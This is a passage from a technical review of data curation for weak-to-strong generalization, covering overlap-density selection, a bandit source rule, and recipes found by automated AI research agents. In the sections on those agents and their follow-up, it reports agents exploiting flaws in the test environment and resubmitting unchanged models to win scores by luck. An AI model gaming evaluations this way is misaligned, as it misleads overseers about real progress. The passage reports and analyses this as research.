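These numbers are reliable only if low confidence indicates a hard pattern. A supervisor may also have low confidence because a question is ambiguous, the text is garbled or people disagree about the answer. HH-RLHF consists of human preferences, so some of its "hard-only" examples probably pair replies of similar quality. Because the overlap score depends on the single closest hard-only example, one garbled text in that group can give a high score to everything that resembles it.

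Confident mistakes are a more serious problem. If the supervisor is confidently wrong about a hard-only example, the example passes the confidence cut and then gets a high overlap score because it resembles the other hard-only examples. The procedure can therefore select the errors a curator most wants to avoid. Ding's audit found many confident errors on difficult questions.

Shin and colleagues simulated the effect of such detection errors. Mixing hard-only points into the selected set did a lot of damage, because their labels were close to random. Mixing in easy-only points did little harm at low rates, but at 30% or more the student relied too heavily on the easy pattern.

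The similarity measure is another weak point. Two film reviews may have similar activations because both are about war films, even if they judge the films differently. The researchers chose the closest-match cosine score after trying averages, medians and ordinary distance. Using raw inputs instead of activations gave noisier results. However, overlap points found with a neural network also worked for XGBoost, a method based on decision trees, so the selection isn't tied to one student model.

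A curator with some gold labels can check the groups directly. If the supervisor is much less accurate on detected overlap points than on easy-only ones, the overlap group probably contains confident mistakes. If even a strong model trained on gold labels does badly on the hard-only group, much of that group is probably noise.

### Does detected overlap predict better students?

Shin and colleagues tested the idea on 19 language datasets with Qwen1.5-0.5B and Llama 3 8B, the same models EleutherAI used. For each dataset, they built training sets of a fixed size in which the share of detected overlap points ranged from 0% to 100%. The student was a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on Llama's frozen activations.

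The student's accuracy generally rose with the overlap share, and the researchers describe three regimes. The student did worse than its supervisor with low overlap, matched or slightly beat it with medium overlap, and came close to the strong ceiling with high overlap. The researchers plot the trend but don't report a correlation coefficient, so it is hard to quantify how well overlap predicts improvement.

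They found a similar pattern on nine datasets where the weak labels came from several sources, such as hand-written rules. A program called Snorkel combined the sources into one label per example, and a small neural network was the student. On many of these datasets, the student began to outperform the combined labels as the overlap share rose.

The regimes are defined partly by how noisy the detection is. If a student fails to improve, the cause could be too little overlap or poor detection, so the hypothesis is hard to refute.

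The comparison also does not separate the effect of overlap from that of confidence. The researchers replaced overlap points with a mixture of easy-only and hard-only points. The detected counts imply that hard-only points made up about 65% of this mixture on average and 90% on HH-RLHF. Raising the overlap share therefore also removed low-confidence labels, so an ordinary confidence filter might have produced much of the gain. A fairer test would compare overlap points with easy-only points of the same confidence.

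Shin and colleagues separated overlap, easy-only and hard-only examples in a simulation, using simple classifiers and 20 features each for the easy and hard patterns. Training on more overlap examples improved accuracy mainly on hard-only examples. Adding easy-only examples didn't improve it, and adding hard-only examples failed because their labels were too noisy. This confirms that the mechanism can work, but the researchers had built the easy and hard patterns into the data.

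### Choosing where to collect data

Overlap density may be most useful before labelling starts, when a curator has several sources and can afford only some of their data. The best source is unknown at first, and every batch spent on finding out is a batch that could have come from a better one. Shin and colleagues handle this with a bandit algorithm, a standard method for choosing repeatedly between options with unknown payoffs. The curator takes one batch from every source and then always chooses the source $s$ with the highest upper confidence bound:

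$$\text{UCB}(s) = \frac{\text{overlap points detected in } s}{\text{examples drawn from } s} + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln T}{n_s}}$$

Here $T$ is the total number of rounds and $n_s$ is the number of rounds spent on source $s$ so far. The second term is a bonus for sources that the curator has rarely tried.

Suppose there are 25 rounds. Source A has had 8 batches with 60% overlap, and source B has had 3 with 40%. Their bounds are

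$$\text{A: } 0.60 + \sqrt{\tfrac{2\ln 25}{8}} = 1.50 \qquad\qquad \text{B: } 0.40 + \sqrt{\tfrac{2\ln 25}{3}} = 1.86,$$

so the next batch comes from B, despite its lower density. If B's density stays at 40%, the curator takes three batches in a row from it before returning to A.

The rule is very cautious. Its bonus depends on the number of batches but not on their size. In the language experiments, a batch typically had about 60 examples, so three batches from B would estimate B's density with a standard error of about 4 percentage points, far smaller than the bonus of 146 points.

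To test the rule, the researchers split each dataset into two sources, one with 90% detected overlap and one with 10%, and ran the rule for 25 rounds. If every batch matched those percentages, the rule would take 21 of the 25 batches from the source with more overlap. About 77% of the data would then be overlap points, compared with 50% for random choice. On Amazon Polarity and DREAM, a set of questions about dialogues, students trained on data the rule selected did better on average over 20 runs than students trained on randomly selected data. The researchers caution that the gains won't always appear, especially where overlap is rare or hard to detect.

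In a simulation with five sources, four had overlap densities between 5% and 20% and the fifth had 80%. The rule chose the fifth source more and more often, and again did better than random choice.

These tests favoured the rule because the researchers built the language sources with the same detection method that the rule then used, so the method was almost certain to tell them apart. They also compared the rule only with random choice, not with choosing the source on which the supervisor was most confident. A second theorem shows that the density of the collected data approaches that of the best source as the rounds go on, but it assumes that the detected overlap is accurate.

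The procedure sets its cut-offs separately for each batch, and a search for a single change point will find one even when the scores rise smoothly. A natural source made up entirely of easy-only examples could therefore appear to contain some overlap. Setting the cut-offs once, on a mixture of all the sources, would make their densities easier to compare.

### Does the hard pattern need teaching?

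A pretrained student may already know the hard pattern. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) gives the example of holding a conversation in an unfamiliar language. This requires logical reasoning, which is hard to learn but useful for many tasks, so a strong model has it from pretraining. It also requires vocabulary and grammar, which are easier but specific to the language, and the student can learn them from a weak supervisor. Moniri and Hassani prove, for a small network and a single training step, that a student can learn the easy component from a weak supervisor and keep the hard one.

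If that is the main mechanism, overlap points have no special value, and clear examples of the easy pattern might be enough. The language experiments of Shin and colleagues don't settle the matter. A linear probe can't create new features, so any hard pattern it used must already have been present in Llama's activations. The probe could learn from the overlap points only how that pattern related to the label.

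Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, analyse a case between the two. Pretraining gives their student the approximate region that contains the relevant feature, but not the feature itself. The student then learns the feature from weak labels, and the number of examples it needs depends on the size of that region, not on the full size of the input. This works when almost all the training inputs relate to the target task, so the choice of examples matters here too, though for a different reason.

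Pretraining does seem to be necessary for weak-to-strong generalization in large language models. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested hundreds of checkpoints saved during the pretraining of two model families, Pythia and OLMo. Only the later checkpoints outperformed their weak supervisors. Success also correlated with how clearly a model represented concepts as directions in its activations. Overlap detection relies on the same kind of structure, so it may work poorly with a model whose activations don't yet represent the hard pattern.

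Some evidence suggests that easy examples alone are not enough. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) reports that, across model families and sizes, models trained on easier data did not consistently do well on harder data. Hase and colleagues had been more optimistic about easy training data. Both studies compared easy and hard questions, but a hard question can still contain an easy pattern.

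No independent team appears to have replicated the language-model results. *The Overlap Paradigm*, a write-up of a course project, provides code for both algorithms but no new measurements. It warns that a student trained almost entirely on overlap points might absorb the supervisor's biases, because every hard pattern it sees comes with an easy one. AI agents in experiments by Wen and colleagues produced a method called "Overlap Density", but it scores examples differently. Shin and colleagues tested only classification in the original experiments and list reasoning and other generative tasks as future work.

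The most informative next experiment would be to train one pretrained student on overlap points and another on easy-only points, with equally accurate labels, and test both on hard-only examples. If the two did equally well, the student would not have needed overlap points to learn the hard pattern.

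## Combined curation recipes found by automated researchers

Most researchers test one kind of curation at a time. A curator can also combine scores, filters, weights and new labels, but a small team can try only a few of the possible combinations. Wen and colleagues used AI agents to search for good ones. In April 2026, they reported that nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 had reached a PGR of 0.97 on a set of chat preferences in five days. Two researchers tuning earlier methods had reached at most 0.23.

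### The search

The weak supervisor was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, and the strong student was Qwen3-4B-Base, a pretrained model without chat training. Each example was a prompt with two replies, A and B, and the task was to say which was better. The training examples came from the preference datasets HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3. The test set combined other examples from these datasets with examples from RM-Bench and RewardBench 2.

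The two researchers spent seven days on four existing methods: training on all the weak labels, training only on the confident ones, unsupervised elicitation, and critic training. In critic training, the student learns to write critiques that help the supervisor judge the replies.

Each agent had its own workspace and access to a shared forum and a server that returned a PGR for any set of predictions, but no gold labels. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, each agent started with a vague direction, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the data. In a second run without these directions, the agents soon converged on a few similar ideas, and PGR reached only about three times the human baseline.

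The comparison with the researchers is a little unfair because they tuned four existing methods, while the agents could invent and combine methods. The agents worked for 800 agent-hours, at a cost of about $18,000.

Wen and colleagues don't say which method reached 0.97, but they describe five others or near relatives in detail:

| Recipe (agents' name) | PGR | Curation | Other parts |
|---|---|---|---|
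| Agreement weights and parameter search (CCS + Evolution Strategy Refinement) | 0.93 | Resampling examples by agreement between the weak label and a probe | Label-free parameter search; combining 16 models; judging each pair in both orders |
| Posterior labels (EM Posterior) | 0.78 | Replacing each weak label with an estimated probability | Ordinary training, repeated as the labels change |
| Overlap-based selection (Overlap Density) | 0.75 | Keeping half of the examples | Ordinary training |
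| Confident examples first (MDL Curriculum) | 0.68 | Ordering examples by the supervisor's confidence | Lower learning rate in the second phase |
| Smoothed labels (Epiplexity) | 0.62 | Replacing weak labels with student predictions and softening some of them | Training on each pair in both orders |

### Agreement weights and a parameter search

The recipe with a PGR of 0.93 begins with contrast-consistent search (CCS), which looks for a "truth direction" in a model's activations without using labels. In the usual version, which Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) explain in *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, the researcher records the model's activations for each question once with "yes" added and once with "no". Subtracting the average activation for each word removes most of the difference that comes from the word itself. The researcher then trains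 a probe to give confident, opposite answers to the two versions of each question.

The agents' version contrasts the two orders in which a pair of replies can appear. Let $p$ be the probe's probability that A is better when A comes first, and $q$ its probability that B is better when B comes first. The standard CCS loss is

$$(p+q-1)^2+\min(p,q)^2.$$

A probe that consistently rates A higher, with $p=0.9$ and $q=0.1$, has a loss of 0.01. One that rates neither reply higher, with both values at 0.5, has a loss of 0.25. One that always rates the first reply higher, with both values at 0.9, has a loss of 1.45.

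The full recipe has five steps:

1. Fit a CCS probe to each layer of the student and keep the one with the lowest loss. The loss can't tell a truth direction from its exact opposite, so choose the sign that agrees with most of the weak labels.
2. Give each example a weight. If the probe and the weak label agree, the weight is the higher of their two confidence levels. If they disagree, it is the lower one multiplied by a small number $\varepsilon$.
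3. Draw a new training set in proportion to the weights, include each pair in both orders, and train the student for one pass on the supervisor's probabilities.
4. Improve the student with an evolution strategy. This method nudges a small set of added parameters in a random direction and in its opposite, compares the results, and moves the parameters towards the better one.
5. Repeat everything with 16 random seeds and combine the models' predictions, leaving out the most extreme 15% at each end.

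Suppose the probe is 70% confident and the supervisor is 90% confident. If they agree, the example's weight is 0.9. If they disagree and $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, its weight is 0.07. The recipe therefore draws an example they agree on about 13 times as often as one they disagree on.

The curation ends with the resampling in step 3. The evolution strategy uses neither weak nor gold labels. It measures each version of the student on 200 random training examples by

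$$\text{fitness} = \text{average of } \big(1-|p+q-1|\big)\,|2p-1|,$$

where $p$ and $q$ are now the student's own probabilities. An answer with $p=0.9$ and $q=0.2$ contributes 0.72, and an undecided one contributes nothing.

A student that always preferred the longer reply, with complete confidence, would get a perfect fitness of 1. After the third step, only the student's starting point ties it to the intended task, which could be a problem on other datasets. In Canavan and colleagues' tests of salient features, most methods tracked the political leaning of a claim better than its truth. When the task was to spot malicious sequences of computer commands, unsupervised methods did poorly, partly because of irrelevant features such as length. The researchers did not test methods that also use weak labels, and such methods might prevent some of these failures.

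It isn't clear how much of the 0.93 comes from curation. Wen and colleagues report that the agents usually ran ablations and removed parts that didn't help, but they don't break down how much each part of this recipe contributed. Combining 16 models probably helps whatever the labels are, and can inflate PGR if the ceiling model doesn't get the same treatment. Suppose the supervisor scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling 80%, for a PGR of 0.75. If combining models adds two points to the student, PGR rises to 0.85. If it adds two points to the ceiling as well, PGR is only 0.77. Wen and colleagues don't mention combining several gold-trained models for the ceiling.

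### Estimating the probability that each label is right

The posterior method, which has a PGR of 0.78, consists almost entirely of curation. It treats the weak label as evidence about which reply is better and combines it with the student's prediction.

First, the untrained student judges each pair under several prompts and in both orders. With three prompts, this gives six margins, each the log-probability of A minus the log-probability of B. The average margin determines the prior probability that A is better, before taking the weak label into account. For example, an average of −0.41 gives a prior of 40%.

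The method next models the supervisor's errors, letting the error rates depend on four features: the supervisor's confidence, the average margin, how much the margins vary between prompts, and whether the supervisor and student agree. It fits the rates without gold labels, by choosing those that make the observed weak labels most likely. The corrections described earlier used a single confusion matrix for all examples, usually estimated from gold labels.

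Bayes' rule then combines the two. Let $\pi$ be the prior for A. Let $t$ be the chance that the supervisor says "A" when A is better, and $f$ the chance that it says "A" when B is better. If the weak label is "A", the posterior is

$$P(\text{A is better}\mid\text{label A})=\frac{t\,\pi}{t\,\pi+f\,(1-\pi)}.$$

With $\pi=0.4$, $t=0.8$ and $f=0.3$,

$$\frac{0.8\times0.4}{0.8\times0.4+0.3\times0.6}=\frac{0.32}{0.50}=0.64.$$

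The student gave B the higher probability, but the supervisor's label raises the probability of A to 64%. If the prior for A had been 20%, the posterior would have been 40%, and the new label would have favoured B. If the supervisor were equally likely to give the label "A" whether the correct answer was A or B, the weak label would carry no information and the posterior would equal the prior.

The method softens the uncertain posteriors, then runs two rounds of expectation–maximisation. In each round, it trains the student on the current posteriors, re-estimates the supervisor's error rates using the student's new predictions, and computes new labels with Bayes' rule. In the example, if the trained student gave A only 30% and the error rates stayed the same, the posterior would fall from 64% to 53%.

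Without gold labels, the method has to estimate the supervisor's errors from the student's predictions. If the student is consistently wrong about some kind of reply, correct weak labels for those replies will look like mistakes, and the method may replace them. The agreement feature is circular, because it depends on the weak label that the error model is supposed to predict. The results are therefore not true Bayesian posteriors, though they may still be useful training labels. Wen and colleagues suggest that this approach might do worse than simple self-distillation, in which the student trains on its own predictions.

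### Keeping the half that fits the student's representation

The recipe that the agents called "Overlap Density" shares a name with the method of Shin and colleagues but not its procedure. It converts each example into a vector with the untrained student and adds up four scores:

- how well a simple classifier, fitted to the other examples, predicts the weak label from the vector;
- how many of the nearest neighbours have the same weak label;
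- how close those neighbours are, so that common kinds of example score higher;
- how near the supervisor's confidence is to 89%.

The recipe first puts the scores on a common scale by measuring how many standard deviations each one is above or below its average. It then keeps the top half of the examples, balanced between the two classes, and trains the student on them in the ordinary way.

The last score is unusual because it penalises labels for being too certain. The agents reasoned that near-certain labels may depend on a shortcut and very uncertain ones may be noise. Labels with 100% and 50% confidence have entropies equally far from the target, so they get the same penalty.

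The PGR of 0.75 is easier to interpret than the 0.93 because it comes from curation alone. The methods the two researchers had tuned included training only on the supervisor's confident labels, and none scored above 0.23. Choosing examples that fit the student's representation therefore seems to work much better on this task than choosing them by the supervisor's confidence.

EleutherAI's filters, described earlier, used two of the same signals and did worse than training on all the data. The agents' recipe combines more signals and drops half of the data instead of a tenth, but the task and the models were also different. The agents could also adjust their settings by checking the test score, so it is hard to tell whether the recipe itself is better.

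### Confident examples first, then everything

A much simpler recipe reached 0.68. The student trains for two passes on the half of the data with the most confident weak labels, then continues on all the data for three more passes at half the learning rate. The agents reasoned that the student should learn reliable patterns first and make only small changes when it trains on the noisier labels.

This is in effect a mild form of weighting. If a pass at half the learning rate counts as half a pass, confident examples get 3.5 passes and the rest get 1.5, so a doubtful label has about 43% of the influence of a confident one. The order may matter too, because by the second phase the student already leans toward particular predictions on the doubtful examples.

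The recipe uses the same information as an ordinary confidence filter, yet its PGR was about three times that of the best human baseline. Part of the gain could come from the training order and part from keeping the doubtful half, but the recipe also sets the number of passes and the learning rates, which are not curation. Since overtraining can undo a student's gains, a good schedule alone might account for some of the improvement.

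### Softening labels that the student cannot learn

The recipe with a PGR of 0.62 keeps every example but changes the labels in two stages:

1. Split the data in half, train the strong model on the weak labels in each half, and use it to relabel the other half, as Ye and colleagues did.
2. Train the strong model on the new labels and record how much the loss on each example falls between its first and last appearance. Soften the labels of the 40% with the smallest falls, then train the final student on all the data.

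The softened label is a blend of the new label $\hat y$ and an even split:

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\hat y+\tfrac{1}{2}\varepsilon,\qquad \varepsilon=\left(1-\frac{r}{0.4}\right)^2.$$

Here $r$ is the example's rank, from 0 for the smallest fall in loss to 1 for the largest. At $r=0.2$, $\varepsilon$ is 0.25, so a 90% label becomes 80%. At $r=0$, the label becomes 50%. Unlike dropping the example, setting its label to 50% pulls a confident student back towards uncertainty.

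The agents treated a small fall in loss as a sign of noise, but the fall can also be small because the student already predicted the label well at the start. If the loss on a correct label falls only from 0.10 to 0.05, the recipe may soften that label. Like other scores based on training loss, this one also misses systematic errors that the student learns easily. Both problems may help explain why this recipe was the weakest of the five, although the differences between the recipes are hard to interpret.

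### How unlimited scoring affects the results

The agents could submit predictions as often as they liked and receive a PGR each time. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this effectively turned the test set into a validation set, so the reported figures are partly due to luck.

If PGR varies between random seeds with a standard deviation of 0.05, the best of 100 runs is typically about 0.13 above the method's true average. In an extreme case, an agent tried many seeds, picked the one with the highest test score, used that model to train the next generation and repeated the process. Some of the luck from each round could carry over to the next.

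Luck of this size can't plausibly explain a rise from 0.23 to 0.93, but it could easily explain the difference between 0.78 and 0.75, so the order of the recipes isn't very reliable. Testing on RM-Bench and RewardBench 2 doesn't remove the problem, because the agents also received scores on those examples.

The agents also exploited flaws in the test environment, and Anthropic disqualified the entries its researchers caught. Limiting submissions would have helped only if the limit had been around ten over hundreds of hours of work. Wen and colleagues recommend testing the resulting methods on entirely new datasets.

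### Transfer to mathematics, code and a larger model

The researchers applied two of the agents' methods to new tasks, which were to judge whether a solution to a mathematics problem was correct and whether a piece of code was correct. They could adjust settings such as the learning rate but could not add or remove parts of a method.

The best method had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, which was still about twice the human baseline. The runner-up reached 0.75 on mathematics but made results worse on code. Wen and colleagues think this happened because it relied heavily on the untrained student's predictions, which were much less accurate for code. The posterior method would probably have the same weakness, since it uses those predictions as its prior.

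These results are stronger evidence than the chat scores because the agents did not develop the two methods on these tasks. Adjusting the settings may still have raised the figures somewhat. Both tasks also used the same two small models, so the results don't show whether a recipe works with a different supervisor or a larger student.

The researchers tested the posterior method at larger scale on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training system and a dataset of preferences about helpfulness. The best configuration improved the score by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. The posterior method's PGR was 0.78, well below the best method's 0.97, so the trial provides little evidence of how the best method would perform on a larger model. Anthropic's summary describes the tested method as the agents' most effective, and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*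 repeats the claim, but the technical report identifies it as the posterior method.

Wen and colleagues think the main problem was that the base model's preferences were too weak to correct the labels. Bayes' rule shows why that matters. With the error rates in the earlier example, the method changes a label from A to B only if the prior for A is below

$$\frac{f}{t+f}=\frac{0.3}{0.8+0.3}\approx 27\%,$$

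which requires a margin of about −1 or lower. If all the margins are close to zero, every prior is close to 50%, and every "A" label with these error rates gets a posterior of about 73%. The labels become softer, but none of them change sides.

The researchers asked the model only to choose between A and B in a single token. Letting it reason before answering might have produced stronger preferences, but they did not test this.

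### Follow-up work

No independent team appears to have published a replication as of early December 2026. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) used a task based on the released environment for a different purpose. They collected transcripts of agents working on 13 research tasks and tested whether language models could find the commands an agent had used to cheat. They did not compute PGR, so their results neither confirm nor contradict the recipes.

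Two members of the original team took part in a larger follow-up on a different problem. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents running Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small models, such as deception and sycophancy. This time, the researchers kept one benchmark for each behaviour completely hidden from the agents. The top-scoring method beat the untrained model on all ten hidden benchmarks, which is better evidence of real improvement than a score the agents could check repeatedly.

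In the follow-up, the researchers confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods. In 26 of those, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping to get a better score by luck, and one of these reruns reached the top three for its task. Chen and colleagues note that even without cheating, the best of about 150 scored methods will look better than it really is.

Two other findings are relevant to the April recipes, although neither involved weak labels. Methods that agents developed against a single benchmark did not generalise well, which is a reason for caution about a search that used only chat preferences. When the researchers restricted the training objective in some runs and the data in others, the objective seemed to matter more. If the same is true of weak-to-strong training, label-free steps such as the parameter search may account for more of the 0.93 than the weights do.

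## How filtering removes hard and high-stakes cases

A reliability filter can make a training set much cleaner while removing almost all of its hard examples. Suppose a curator has 10,000 weakly labelled examples, 9,000 routine and 1,000 hard. The supervisor labels 90% of the routine examples and 50% of the hard ones correctly. A filter then keeps 5,400 routine examples, of which 98% have correct labels, and 50 hard ones, of which 70% do.

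| | Before filtering | After filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | 10,000 | 5,450 |
| Overall purity | 86% | 97.7% |
| Hard examples | 1,000 | 50 |
| Hard examples as a share of the data | 10% | 0.9% |
| Hard examples with correct labels | 500 | 35 |

Overall purity doesn't show the loss of hard examples, because too few remain to affect it much. Even if all 50 remaining hard examples had wrong labels, purity would still be 97.1%.

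Giving the surviving hard examples more weight doesn't solve the problem. To make up 10% of the data again, each would have to count 12 times. The student would still have only 50 hard inputs to learn from, and the 15 wrong labels among them would count 12 times too. Those 50 are probably also unusual for hard examples, since the supervisor was confident about them.

The student's average accuracy can hide the damage as well. Suppose filtering makes the student better at routine cases and worse at hard ones, and that a mistake on a hard case does 20 times as much harm. For every 1,000 cases, of which 100 are hard, the results might be:

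| | Trained on all labels | Trained on filtered labels |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on routine cases | 90 | 54 |
| Errors on hard cases | 30 | 45 |
| Accuracy | 88.0% | 90.1% |
| Total harm | 690 | 954 |

Filtering raises accuracy by two points but raises harm by 38%. The filtered student makes 36 fewer errors on routine cases and 15 more on hard ones, so filtering increases total harm whenever an error on a hard case does more than 2.4 times as much harm as one on a routine case.

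These numbers are invented. How closely real filtering resembles them depends on how many hard examples the filter removes and whether the student needs those examples.

### Stricter thresholds left easier questions

Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, measured the first of these directly. A small chat model answered each math question ten times, reasoning step by step. Its most common answer became the weak label, and its self-consistency became the label's reliability score. The researchers then trained a much larger model on the labels whose scores reached a threshold.

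Raising the threshold made the labels more accurate, but the remaining questions were easier. On MATH, where problems are rated from 1 to 5 for difficulty, the average rating of the retained problems fell from 3.48 to 2.66. The share of counting and probability problems fell from 10.79% to 4.31% under strict filtering.

The student's accuracy rose and then fell. These are the results on GSM8K, where Llama 3 8B supervised Llama 3 70B and a DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters supervised one with 67 billion:

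| Labels used for training | Llama 3 student | DeepSeek student |
|---|---|---|
| All | 75.2 | 62.4 |
| At least 3 of 10 answers agree | 79.4 | 68.7 |
| At least 5 | 79.0 | 69.7 |
| At least 7 | 80.3 | 71.1 |
| At least 9 | 80.1 | 68.4 |
| All 10 | 78.2 | 67.6 |
| Gold labels | 80.4 | 75.7 |

The test has 1,319 questions, so each figure has a standard error of a little over one point, and the small differences between neighbouring thresholds mean little. But both students did worse when all ten answers had to agree than when only seven had to, though the strictest filter was still better than no filter.

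On MATH, the strictest filter left the Llama student slightly below its own supervisor. The accuracies for this dataset need some caution, because the paper reports the unfiltered Llama student's accuracy as 18.2% in the text and 27.2% in the tables. The best threshold was seven in ten for Llama on both datasets but three in ten for DeepSeek on MATH, where the supervisor solved only 11.4% of the test problems.

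Shi and colleagues blame the decline on the loss of difficult and varied questions. That is plausible, but a stricter threshold also leaves fewer examples, and they did not compare the filtered sets with larger or smaller sets of the same difficulty. Some of the decline may come from having less data.

### Letting the student answer the discarded questions

Their remedy is a selective form of relabelling:

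1. Filter the weak labels and train the strong model on those that remain.
2. Have this student answer the discarded questions, several times each.
3. Bring a question back only if the student's answers are consistent enough, with the most common answer as its new label.
4. Train the original strong model again, on both sets together.

Returning questions to the training set brought its difficulty and topic mix close to those of the original data. On GSM8K, the Llama student's PGR was 7.19% with all the weak labels, 98.56% with the best filter and 120.50% after the second stage. For DeepSeek, the corresponding figures were 51.39%, 83.33% and 90.04%.

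The Llama percentages look larger than the accuracy gains behind them because the supervisor and ceiling were only 5.6 points apart. Filtering added 5.1 points of accuracy, and the second stage, which brought questions back, added another 1.2 points, or 16 test questions. The researchers tried 16 combinations of thresholds and reported the best. Accuracy across all 16 averaged 80.6%, compared with 79.9% for the same first-stage filters alone, so the second stage added about 0.7 points on average.

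An ablation gives clearer evidence about the third step. The researchers tried returning all the discarded questions with the student's answers, whether or not those answers were consistent. The averages in the third column are calculated from the published results:

| First-stage threshold | Filter only | Consistent answers returned, average of four thresholds | All answers returned |
|---|---|---|---|
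| 5 of 10 | 79.0 | 80.0 | 78.3 |
| 6 of 10 | 80.1 | 81.0 | 78.8 |
| 7 of 10 | 80.3 | 80.8 | 80.3 |
| 8 of 10 | 80.1 | 80.5 | 79.6 |

Returning everything never helped and usually did some harm. The hard questions were useful only when they came back with fairly reliable labels.

The second filter has the same weakness as the first, although it removes fewer questions. Questions that neither model answers consistently never return to the training set, and questions that the student consistently gets wrong return with wrong labels. A third round slightly raised DeepSeek's accuracy on GSM8K, from 72.9% to 73.8%. The gains were also small on SciQ, a classification task with less room to improve. With Qwen-1.8B supervising Qwen-14B, accuracy rose from 88.6% to 89.4% with filtering and to 89.7% after the second stage.

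### Rare groups and misleading shortcuts

Some cases are hard because a shortcut that normally works gives the wrong answer. Waterbirds, for example, is a set of photographs for training models to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In 95% of the training photographs, the bird appears against the matching background, so a model can do well by looking at the background. It will then fail on the other 5%, which show waterbirds on land and landbirds over water. Researchers call this kind of misleading pattern a spurious correlation and the exceptions a minority group.

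Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, asked how the size of that group affects the student. Two shares matter. One is $\eta_\ell$, the minority's share of the gold-labelled data that trained the supervisor, and the other is $\eta_u$, its share of the data that the supervisor labels for the student. Their theory covers linear models. In the simplest case, the two models represent the groups in unrelated ways and weak labels are plentiful. The student's advantage over its supervisor is then proportional to

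$$k + D\left[(\eta_t-\eta_\ell)^2-(\eta_u-\eta_\ell)^2\right].$$

Here $\eta_t$ is the minority's share of the test data, $k$ is the number of dimensions in which the supervisor represents the groups, and $D$ measures how far apart the groups are in that representation. If the expression is negative, the student does worse than its supervisor, no matter how many weak labels it trains on.

A filter that drops minority examples lowers $\eta_u$. Take $k=1$, $D=10$, a test set that is half minority, and a filter that reduces the minority from 50% to 5% of the student's data:

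| Supervisor's training data | Advantage before filtering | Advantage after filtering |
|---|---|---|
| 50% minority | 1.0 | −1.0 |
| 5% minority | 1.0 | 3.0 |

The same filter severely harms one student model and helps the other. This result is only a rough guide to real filtering, because the theory assumes that the minority examples left after filtering are a random sample of their group.

Experiments with images mostly followed this pattern. Liu and colleagues trained only the final layers of ten pairs of pretrained vision models on four datasets. Raising the minority's share of the student's data increased the student's advantage in 36 of 40 cases when the supervisor had learned from balanced data. When the supervisor had learned from skewed data, raising that share to 50% reduced the advantage in 32 of 40 cases. A supervisor that relies on the background probably mislabels most of the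 exceptions, so adding exceptions gives the student more wrong labels.

The researchers then tested a remedy that uses the student's own confidence. After ordinary training on the weak labels, they kept the examples on which the student was most confident and retrained it on those with a different loss:

$$\frac{1-p^{\,q}}{q}$$

Compared with the usual loss, this one multiplies each label's influence on the student by $p^{\,q}$, where $p$ is the probability the student assigns to the weak label and $q$ is a setting between 0 and 1. With $q=0.7$, a label keeps 93% of its influence if the student assigns it a 90% probability, but only 4% if the student assigns it a 1% probability.

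Average accuracy improved in 67 of 70 comparisons. The next table shows the relative improvement in accuracy on whichever group the student handled worst:

| Dataset | Supervisor trained on skewed data, student on balanced data | Supervisor trained on balanced data, student on skewed data |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 32% | 10% |
| BFFHQ (faces, with age linked to gender) | 4% | 4% |
| BG-COCO (cats indoors, dogs outdoors) | 4% | 12% |

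In the first setting, the confident examples came almost entirely from the majority group. Keeping only these examples removed nearly all the exceptions, yet the student improved on the exceptions. The retained labels were almost all correct, and many of the discarded ones would have taught the student to rely on the shortcut.

Whether dropping a rare group helps depends largely on how accurate its labels are. Suppose the student model's data include 200 photographs of landbirds over water. If the supervisor labels only 60 of them correctly, their average pull is $2\times0.3-1=-0.4$, and the student model will do better without them. If it labels 160 correctly, the pull is $+0.6$, and dropping them removes most of the evidence that the background doesn't determine the answer. A curator who can identify the group needs only about 50 gold labels to tell these two cases apart.

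The results in the second column of the table are harder to explain. The supervisor's labels should have been fairly good in that setting, and the exceptions were already scarce, so the theory gives a reason to expect that removing more of them would do harm. But accuracy on the worst group fell by 3 to 6 points when the researchers kept the new loss and skipped the selection. They suggest that confident examples show all the relevant features clearly, which keeps the student from relying too much on any one of them. They checked which groups the confident examples came from in the first setting but not in the second, so the exceptions may have survived selection in the second.

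The method may also need more supervision than it seems to. It trains without group labels, but the researchers tuned the share of examples to keep and the value of $q$, and when they needed a validation set, they held out part of a balanced, gold-labelled test set.

### Learning hard tasks from easy examples

Losing the hard examples would matter much less if a student could learn to handle them from easy ones, and in January 2024 Hase and colleagues found that it often can. They gave Llama 2 70B easy or hard examples, either up to ten in the prompt or 160 for training, and tested it on hard questions. Easy examples usually produced 70% to 100% of the improvement that hard examples did. The result held for several definitions of difficulty, including school grade, expert ratings and the number of reasoning steps.

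Easy examples could even be better than hard ones if their labels were cleaner. In one test on science questions, the researchers deliberately mislabelled some of the training data, at twice the rate for college questions as for high-school ones. Once the error rates reached 20% for college questions and 10% for high-school questions, training on the high-school questions gave higher accuracy on the college test than training on the college questions. Filtering makes a similar trade when it removes hard examples with unreliable labels and keeps easy ones with good labels.

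The benefit shrank as the gap in difficulty grew. For college science questions, recovery was 74% with eighth-grade examples in the prompt and 57% with third-grade ones. The researchers think that easy examples mainly bring out knowledge the model already has. They couldn't rule out that the model had seen some of the test questions during pretraining.

Newer studies are less encouraging. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, based difficulty on which questions models actually get wrong. They took the results of more than 4,000 language models on each of six benchmarks and fitted a standard model from educational testing, in which a model of ability $\theta$ answers a question of difficulty $\beta$ correctly with probability

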